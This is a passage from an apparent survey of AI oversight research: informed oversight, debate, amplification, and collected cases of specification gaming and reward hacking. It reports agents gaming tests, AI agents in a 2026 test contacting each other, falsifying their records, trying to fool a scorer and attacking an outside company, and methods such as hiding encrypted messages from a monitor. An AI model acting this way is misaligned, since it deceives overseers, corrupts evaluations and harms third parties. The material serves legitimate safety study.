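One example is a Sudoku-like puzzle with many solutions, where U is high for any partly filled grid that can be completed. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of the solution. B may be the better solver, but B's own solutions will mostly differ from A's, so B can't tell whether this grid can be completed. In this case, the fix is easy because A can hand over the rest of the solution too.

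A one-way function, such as SHA-256, is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose U is high for strings produced by applying the function to an input that begins with 111. B can't recognize such a string, but A can again prove that it qualifies by revealing the input.

If the goal is reversed, U is high for strings that do *not* come from any short input beginning with 111, and the intended behavior is to output a random string. A can cheat with a single computation. Because A has no input to reveal this time, B would have to rule out every candidate. If 100 unknown bits follow the 111, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and checking a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years. B could require A to pick its string by a provably random method, but that requirement doesn't carry over to problems that look very different.

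Taylor and colleagues gave a more concrete version, in which A has to draw pictures of cats without passing messages to a third system, C. The lowest-order bits of an image barely affect its colors, and in an honest picture they would be random. If A encrypts a message with C's public key and puts it in those bits, they still look random to anyone without C's private key. However clever B is, it can't tell the two kinds of picture apart, so it can't reward honest pictures without also rewarding ones that hide messages.

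Plagiarism is the most realistic case. A system that writes a novel may be much less intelligent than the person who reads it. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the system might copy a book and apply a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search would miss the copying. A person comparing the two books would notice it at once, but would first need to know which book was copied.

Misspecified and gamed objectives are a worse problem when the agent is smarter than its overseer. Christiano's example is an agent that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. The agent searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude "I wasn't attacked", such as disabling the alarms. The owner could watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a harmful sequence of bits can look innocent to someone who doesn't know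 what it does. The agent may also have learned patterns in training that the owner never noticed in the same data.

### Christiano on reward engineering

Christiano's essay on reward engineering distinguished this problem from several he thought more straightforward, one of which is that people are bad at giving absolute scores. Suppose an overseer judges whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice by estimating her happiness a year from now with and without it, then subtracting. The errors in the two estimates will be much larger than any difference the coffee makes. It is better to compare two actions directly, with a function C(a, a′) that measures how much better a is than a′. Two agents can then propose actions a and a′, with the first earning C(a, a′) and the second C(a′, a). At the equilibrium of this game, neither agent does anything clearly worse than an alternative it could think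 of.

Nobody can train an agent by waiting 40 years for each result, so the overseer has to reward actions according to their predicted consequences. In a sense, that limits the agent to the overseer's foresight. If the overseer's values are uncertain, comparing the possible values requires a common unit, such as a dollar added to the user's bank account. But any version of the overseer who thinks dollars are worthless will value everything else at an enormous number of dollars, and will therefore dominate the decision.

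Christiano didn't expect any reward function to capture human preferences perfectly. He thought it might be enough for one to capture them "for all that the agent can tell", meaning that when two outcomes earn the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. This is the efficiency condition again, and informed oversight is the problem of meeting it.

### Early answers

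The most direct answer is to show B the agent's reasoning along with its output. If B can use everything A knows, A has no private knowledge left to exploit. If the agent paints, B might check which pictures it looked up while working. But the agent may have memorized those pictures in the weights of its neural network, where B can't easily read them. The approach requires B to understand how A works internally, and Taylor and colleagues doubted that 2016 methods for explaining neural networks would be adequate for highly capable systems.

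Christiano also suggested having A submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books a story draws on. B would reward A for the action and for how informative the report is. This scheme can fail when an honest report makes the action look worse. Suppose an original novel earns 7 points, plus 1 for a dull report, while a copied novel earns 9 if A says nothing and 2 if A confesses. With a bonus of 3 for confessing, A scores highest by copying and saying nothing. With a bonus of 10, A scores highest by copying and confessing, so it doesn't write the original novel in either case.

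William Saunders described this flaw in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017) and proposed a fix. B scores each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations, and rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time A plagiarizes a novel and admits it, A earns full marks for both the story and the admission. B then knows the trick, so a second plagiarized novel earns little for either. Each attempt is a separate episode, so A gains nothing by saving an admission for later.

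The arrangement is clever because it rewards A for exposing its own tricks, but Saunders acknowledged its weaknesses. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which leaves very little to learn from. An agent may also be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it, and until then nobody will notice. If an explanation covers only one act, B learns nothing that would help catch the next one.

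Another of Saunders's proposals, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, borrows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principle that punishment should be harsher when an offender is less likely to be caught. If B catches a forbidden action with probability p, B sets the penalty in proportion to 1/p. Suppose plagiarism earns 1 point when it succeeds, and B can check only a thousandth of the library. A penalty of 2,000 points makes the expected reward for copying 0.999 − 2, or about −1, so the agent has no incentive to copy.

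This assumes that A knows whether it is copying. An agent that is unsure will avoid writing about Shakespeare, because it might accidentally duplicate one of the many existing books on him, and will write about an obscure blog post instead. Saunders also noticed that such an agent will prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. For the encrypted cat picture, p is zero, so no penalty is large enough.

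### Refusing what B can't understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in online discussions of AI alignment, later asked Christiano why B couldn't simply give a low score to any action it didn't understand.

Christiano's main reply was that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that may never take them will lose out to agents that may. The actions B understands also can't be cleanly separated from the rest, because any real action has many consequences that B foresees and many that B doesn't.

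Dai suggested that B could accept an action because it had worked before. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the agent may know why the action only appeared to work. Dai then proposed that B ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. B would sometimes approve a bad idea, but B also makes mistakes when acting alone. Christiano thought the cases differ, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan normally understands why it works, unless they got lucky or found it by a very powerful search.

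Dai's last objection, that people also rely on what worked before, seems to deserve more weight than it got. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try many defenses, hit on one that happens to blind the detector, and keep using it. Christiano had already conceded that relying on what worked is too useful to give up and that it carries the same risk. People therefore pose this danger too, but an artificial agent that tries far more options than a person does will find far more of the detector's blind spots.

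Dai also pointed out that the agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including an unrelated train of thought that happens to trigger an error in B's scoring. B could then inspect the agent's plans without finding any plan to deceive.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, since one agent might find a flaw in another's answer that the overseer can't. Two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither agent has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

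"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a user should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have felt sure and been wrong. The debate ends when one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. All the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali would be far too many to read, but strong opponents should steer toward the point that decides the answer.

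Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an open empirical question and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. The letters x and y stand for statements by the debaters, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

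| How H is used | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| H answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One agent offers evidence | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice speaks, then Bob objects | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. Irving and colleagues observed that a debate before a fast judge can settle any of these problems if both sides play perfectly.

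For example, suppose Alice tells a judge that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total into primes below 50 and primes above. The true counts are 15 and 10, but hers must add up to 26, so she says 15 and 11. Bob points to the upper half, and she has to split that count too. After about seven splits, she is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. For a 100-digit limit, this takes only around 330 splits, although nobody could list all the primes involved.

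The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which matters for the earlier examples. Debate would settle the Sudoku case easily. In the reversed one-way-function case, Bob can expose Alice by producing the input she used, but finding it is as hopeless for him as it was for B. Theorists have since worked on such gaps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2023 protocol in which an honest debater with modest computing power can compete with one that has exponentially more. A 2025 protocol is meant to handle arguments that are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

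### Four or six pixels

Language models in 2018 couldn't hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

Two debaters could see the whole image. One had to name the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which then picked the digit it found more likely of the two. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits, and the honest debater got credit only if it beat every one.

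The honest side won much less often when the liar could change its answer during the game instead of having to commit to one digit in advance. Its win rate fell to 74.4 percent in the six-pixel games and 59.7 percent in the four-pixel games. In most of the successful lies, the liar passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest side from refuting an 8 in the obvious way, by pointing to an empty spot where the 8 would have ink.

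The debaters here were search algorithms that tried thousands of continuations for each move, with full access to the judge. More importantly, they couldn't show the judge false pixels. Their advantage was having seen something the judge hadn't, which is easier to share than an advantage in reasoning. The paper reports that the honest player also had the advantage in informal games between people about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog.

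Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe what they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other's rebuttal may depend on premises that the judge rejects. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy.

### Iterated amplification

The other 2018 scheme makes the overseer stronger by giving it assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert H and an untrained model X. H receives a hard question, breaks it into easier ones, passes these to copies of X, and combines the answers. H and the copies of X form a team called Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give the team's answer on its own.

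At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only simple questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then delegate simple questions to X, so the two together can answer slightly harder ones, which X also learns to answer. The team of H and X is always somewhat more capable than X alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

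Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems:

- applying a shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times in a row
- working out the value of one variable in a chain of 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point

The shuffle shows why splitting a question helps. To find where an item lands after 64 shuffles, you can ask where it lands after 32, then where an item starting from that position lands after another 32.

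Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, which is much less work if a person has to supply the examples.

No person took part in the experiments, however. A hand-written program split the problems, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real problems. X also learned by imitating the team's answers, so nobody had to score X's own output. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the team to define a reward and train X to maximize it. The team would then be in B's position and need to know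 whatever X knows. DeepMind's recursive reward modeling, proposed the following month, also uses trained assistants to help people judge, and it too depends on the judges, with that help, knowing whatever the agent knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Christiano could answer each objection separately, but the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky saw no single concrete version of the scheme that avoided them all. The toy experiments don't settle this, because they use tasks that people already know how to split up, which avoids most of the choices in dispute.

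### Tests with human judges

By the mid-2020s, language models could argue well enough for researchers to try debate in words. The results varied, in good part with whether the debaters had evidence to show the judge. In experiments on questions about a long text, debate helped judges who couldn't see the text. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when judges could read it, which suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence.

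Evidence also matters when a single AI assistant helps a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an assistant for checking facts. The assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Christiano's reports may likewise make the overseer less careful if they argue for a conclusion.

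Debate seems to help people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while advice from a single AI consultant lowered it by 1.3 percent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the worry about prior beliefs more directly. They chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and had about half of the judges begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific claim, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not rise when a single consultant argued for one answer.

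That is real progress for debate, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Debate mostly removed the judges' initial handicap. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results gave more support to the 2018 suggestion of using several judges. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

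AI judges gained less. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In groups of identical models, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

### Critics and weaker AI judges

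Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI critic helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic substantially improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

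The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so the long exchanges in the 2018 proposal may often be unnecessary when the task is only to check an answer.

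Training a model on a judge's approval tests the judge harder than having it check answers, because a model in training will find whatever errors the judge makes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows this with a small language model and grade-school math problems. Training the model on an AI judge's approval raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. In Christiano's terms, B(y) rose while U(y) stayed about the same. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, raised accuracy slightly and didn't inflate the judge's approval.

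Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then showed that debate can reduce this effect. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary setup, reward kept rising while the judge got worse at recognizing correct answers and the model's accuracy fell. In the debate setup, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

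Debate's peak accuracy was only a little higher, at 74.7 percent against 72.6. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate could also be gamed. In early runs, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward lengthy arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They fixed it by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length when the judge needs the explanation.

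## Collected cases of gamed objectives, 2016 to 2018

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real case of a gamed objective, whereas the vase and the bleach were thought experiments. That case is probably still the field's most repeated example.

OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go along with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

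The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

Rewards for intermediate steps invite this whenever an agent can collect them over and over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put the boat under *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards on the way to a goal so that an agent learns faster. A standard safeguard is to charge the agent for losing ground. Let Φ(s) measure progress in state s, such as meters covered along the course, and pay the agent

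Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. A boat that gains 50 meters and then circles back to where it started earns 50 − 50 = 0, however many laps it does. (With a discount factor γ, the payment is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) Adding a reward of this form, called *potential-based*, never changes which policy is best. In 1998, researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for approaching a target point but didn't charge it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

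OpenAI noted that capturing exactly what people want is often difficult or infeasible, so designers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure, sometimes with dangerous results. It suggested having the agent imitate people, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. People could also rate the agent's attempts, or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent that infers rewards this way, after playing many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road, might conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are much higher.

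### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Researchers who evolve programs had been swapping stories like this for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They put out a call on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and breeds the next generation mostly from the high scorers. The fitness function does the job of a reward function, but the designs improve through selection over generations.

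The anecdotes fall into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, solutions that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Only the first two are about gaming. In one example of exceeded expectations, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

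Peter Krcah's jumping creatures are a clear case of a misspecified fitness function. Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, so he scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Standing still now earned nothing, but evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping or exploiting any fault in the simulated physics.

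Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they passed the test but replicated quickly everywhere else.

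Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal environment. Organisms evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. Taylor and colleagues had worried in 2016 that a good test result might show only that a system can recognize a test. Selection alone produced this effect in Ofria's organisms, which had no understanding.

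In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier by controlling the braking pressure on the cable they hook. The scoring sensibly rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, but they exploited a bug. They braked so hard that the computed force was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a violent stop as a perfectly gentle one.

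But the line between the two categories is blurry. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm placed every atom at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, got another result that violated the laws of physics, and ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues count the carbon case as a misspecified fitness function and the aircraft case as a bug, although in both a physics model failed on an extreme input.

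### Krakovna's list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a master list of cases of gamed objectives. It merged collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, and Lehman and colleagues, and anyone could submit more cases through an online form. Krakovna included behaviors that literally satisfied the stated objective but didn't solve the problem the designer had in mind, and she tried to leave out solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

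The list began with 30 entries, and contributors had added 20 more by the time Krakovna reviewed it. Krakovna estimated in the review that creating and maintaining the list, which many people went on to cite, had taken only about ten hours. Krakovna and colleagues counted about 60 entries in April 2020. The list then nearly stopped growing, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy stored in April 2024, has 62 entries, none about work published after 2021.

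Krakovna's main argument for having a list was that people tend to respond to a single example by saying the designer could just close that loophole. Any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight, but a list of fifty suggests that designers won't think of them all in advance.

The anecdotes support this argument up to a point. Krcah closed one loophole and evolution found another, and the carbon team gave up after two. But several of the stories end with a successful repair. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which foods were poisonous, but the researchers always alternated food and poison. The networks evolved to ignore the food and reverse their previous result. Randomizing the order fixed this. So the list shows that people are bad at foreseeing loopholes, but not that they are unable to close them. The reply "just close this one" works if somebody notices the loophole before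 it has done much damage.

Krakovna's rule also leaves room for judgment. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish two signals, and it relied on logic gates that weren't connected to the rest of the circuit. The list includes it, although it did what Thompson had asked and Lehman and colleagues classify it as a legitimate solution.

### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Krakovna found the list useful for separating two kinds of failure. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to undesired behavior. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

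The boat race is plainly gaming, because the game counted targets correctly but shouldn't have based the score on them. Krakovna's example of tampering was Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops across cubes to change their color while avoiding enemies. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent that completed the first level in an unusual sequence. For reasons the team couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent hopped around collecting points until time ran out. It scored nearly a million points, while the previous best was around 24,000. Krakovna reasoned that the designers had chosen a sensible scoring rule but implemented it incorrectly.

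Krakovna was also the first author of the April 2020 article, which distinguishes gaming from tampering differently. Krakovna and colleagues treat a simulator bug as a false assumption in the task specification, just as the designer of a traffic system might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. They call it tampering only when an agent manipulates the objective where it is physically stored, as code on a computer or as preferences in someone's head. For example, a navigation system could make its users easier to satisfy by nudging them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. The Q*bert agent didn't alter the scoring code, so under this definition it gamed its reward rather than tampering with it.

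The narrower definition seems more useful because designers can use it to decide what to repair. They need to write a better rule if the reward was gamed, or protect the system that applies the rule if the reward was tampered with. Theorists at the time had a broader notion of a "corrupted" reward that covers both.

In the review, Krakovna wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, probably because agents had too few actions available. But one entry on the list comes close. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files. With nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. This is tampering under either definition, though it resulted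 from a random change. Because the competitors benefited equally, selection didn't favor the program that had deleted the files.

It can also be hard to establish what happened. In another trick, the Freiburg agent repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the platform and fell with it. Lehman and colleagues write that a bug kept the game from counting the fall as a lost life, but according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, each fall earned enough points for an extra life. The trick exploits a bug in the first account and is a clever use of the rules in the second. Google DeepMind uses this case as a quiz question in a course, and "it depends" is one of the possible answers.

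### Selected for oddity

Lehman and colleagues called their collection a "greatest hits", and Krakovna's list is selective in the same way. Neither records how many experiments went as planned. If the 62 entries came from a thousand experiments, about 6 percent of objectives were gamed; if they came from a million, about 0.006 percent were. The two collections also overlap, since 14 of the 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues. The quality of the evidence varies too. Some entries come from journal articles, while one comes from a comment on a web forum and another from a tweet about a robot vacuum. (Its owner had rewarded it for speed and penalized it for bumping into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no bumper sensors on the back.)

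Selection also makes gamed objectives look rarer than they are, because experimenters usually treat them as a nuisance, fix them and never publish them. Lehman and colleagues thought misspecified fitness was likely the most common way that digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but they had just read 90 surprising stories, which may have skewed their judgment.

Failures also had only minor consequences in almost every case, since most entries come from games and simulations, where somebody could stop the program and try again. The AI Incident Database's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* classifies the boat race as a "Specification" incident and lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed.

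Still, the lists show that gaming isn't limited to one algorithm. The entries include evolved circuits, deep reinforcement learning and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a fleet-building contest two years in a row by exploiting its rules. One winning tactic was to spend a trillion credits on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships. Krakovna and colleagues predicted that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. If so, getting the specification right becomes more important as algorithms improve. Testing this prediction requires comparing weaker and stronger systems on the same tasks, so anecdotes aren't enough.

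### Measuring the rate in reasoning models

By 2025 the systems in question were *reasoning models*, language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers caught them cheating at chess and tic-tac-toe, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported cheating in software engineering tasks, mostly by OpenAI's o3. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) tested commercial coding agents and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It also found that another language model could detect the unambiguous cases very well, and that hidden extra tests added little.

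The boat found the lagoon during training and then followed the policy it had learned. But these agents are reasoning models, which can work out how an unfamiliar task is scored and find a loophole while attempting it.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to measuring a base rate. They built eight settings, each with a loophole that takes little skill to exploit, and counted how often models used it. In one setting, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. An automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format, and the model has this information. The model games the specification if it invents an answer instead of reporting the empty file. In another setting, the model plays a salesperson who can reach a quota only by recording an invalid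 sale.

A customer-service setting uses a subtler measure. The model must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. If it omits the link for 30 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 20 percentage points. A model that omits the link only by mistake would do so equally often for both groups and score zero.

Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by giving the first more reasoning training. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 43 percent in the settings without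 coding and roughly quadrupled, rising by 301 percent, in the coding ones.

This fits the 2020 prediction fairly well, but some of the untrained models couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat at them, so part of the increase reflects ability rather than willingness. Giving a model more time to reason had only a weak effect overall, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. Telling models not to use the exploit, or giving them a way to abandon the task, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

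The objection about selection still partly applies, because the rates measure how often a model uses a loophole that researchers deliberately left open, not how often ordinary tasks contain one.

### Agents and their scorer, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

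METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack grew out of attempts to fool the test's automatic scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce any task's flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to alter those records or swap the target software for an easier version. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to find answers. By METR's account, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags alone would probably have earned them a passing score.

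Krakovna had guessed that agents didn't tamper with their rewards because they had too few actions to choose from. These agents had many more, and hundreds of them spent days trying to tamper with their rewards. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's sample falsified parts of their own records, though every instance METR noticed was a small test. METR saw no general method of fooling the scorer succeed in the period it examined.

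The failure also did more harm than earlier ones, some of it to an outside company. It is less clear whether we can learn much from it about ordinary products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. METR studied only about a week of activity and did not examine how training had produced the behavior. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which it called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

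### Cheating that spreads between agents

The incident was too complicated to show what caused agents to join in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this question, with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer it required.

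When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that one sentence, included only in the teams' instructions, caused the difference. It said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. Of the single agents shown that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without it.

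Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labeled "accepted". Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final figure to 12 percent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when they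 moved on to another problem. Cheating did carry over in a different experiment, where agents continued in the same conversation. Seventy percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't.

At least two effects probably contribute to the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result. A cheat also shows the agent working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass, which would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

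Either way, these results don't fit well with the 2016 picture of a designer who forgets to mention something. The boat's objective left out finishing the race, but Vaid's agents had the designer's intention in writing they could read, and many of them followed the test instead. That written rule was already clear, though a better-written objective would presumably help.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Behavior also differed widely between models. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never cheated. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 experiment, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

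## Written rewards as incomplete contracts, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI could have fixed the reward in its boat race by rewarding the boat for finishing. Researchers at Berkeley thought written rewards would always leave something out, because nobody can write down everything they care about in every situation a machine might face. They wanted machines to treat a written reward as evidence about what people want.

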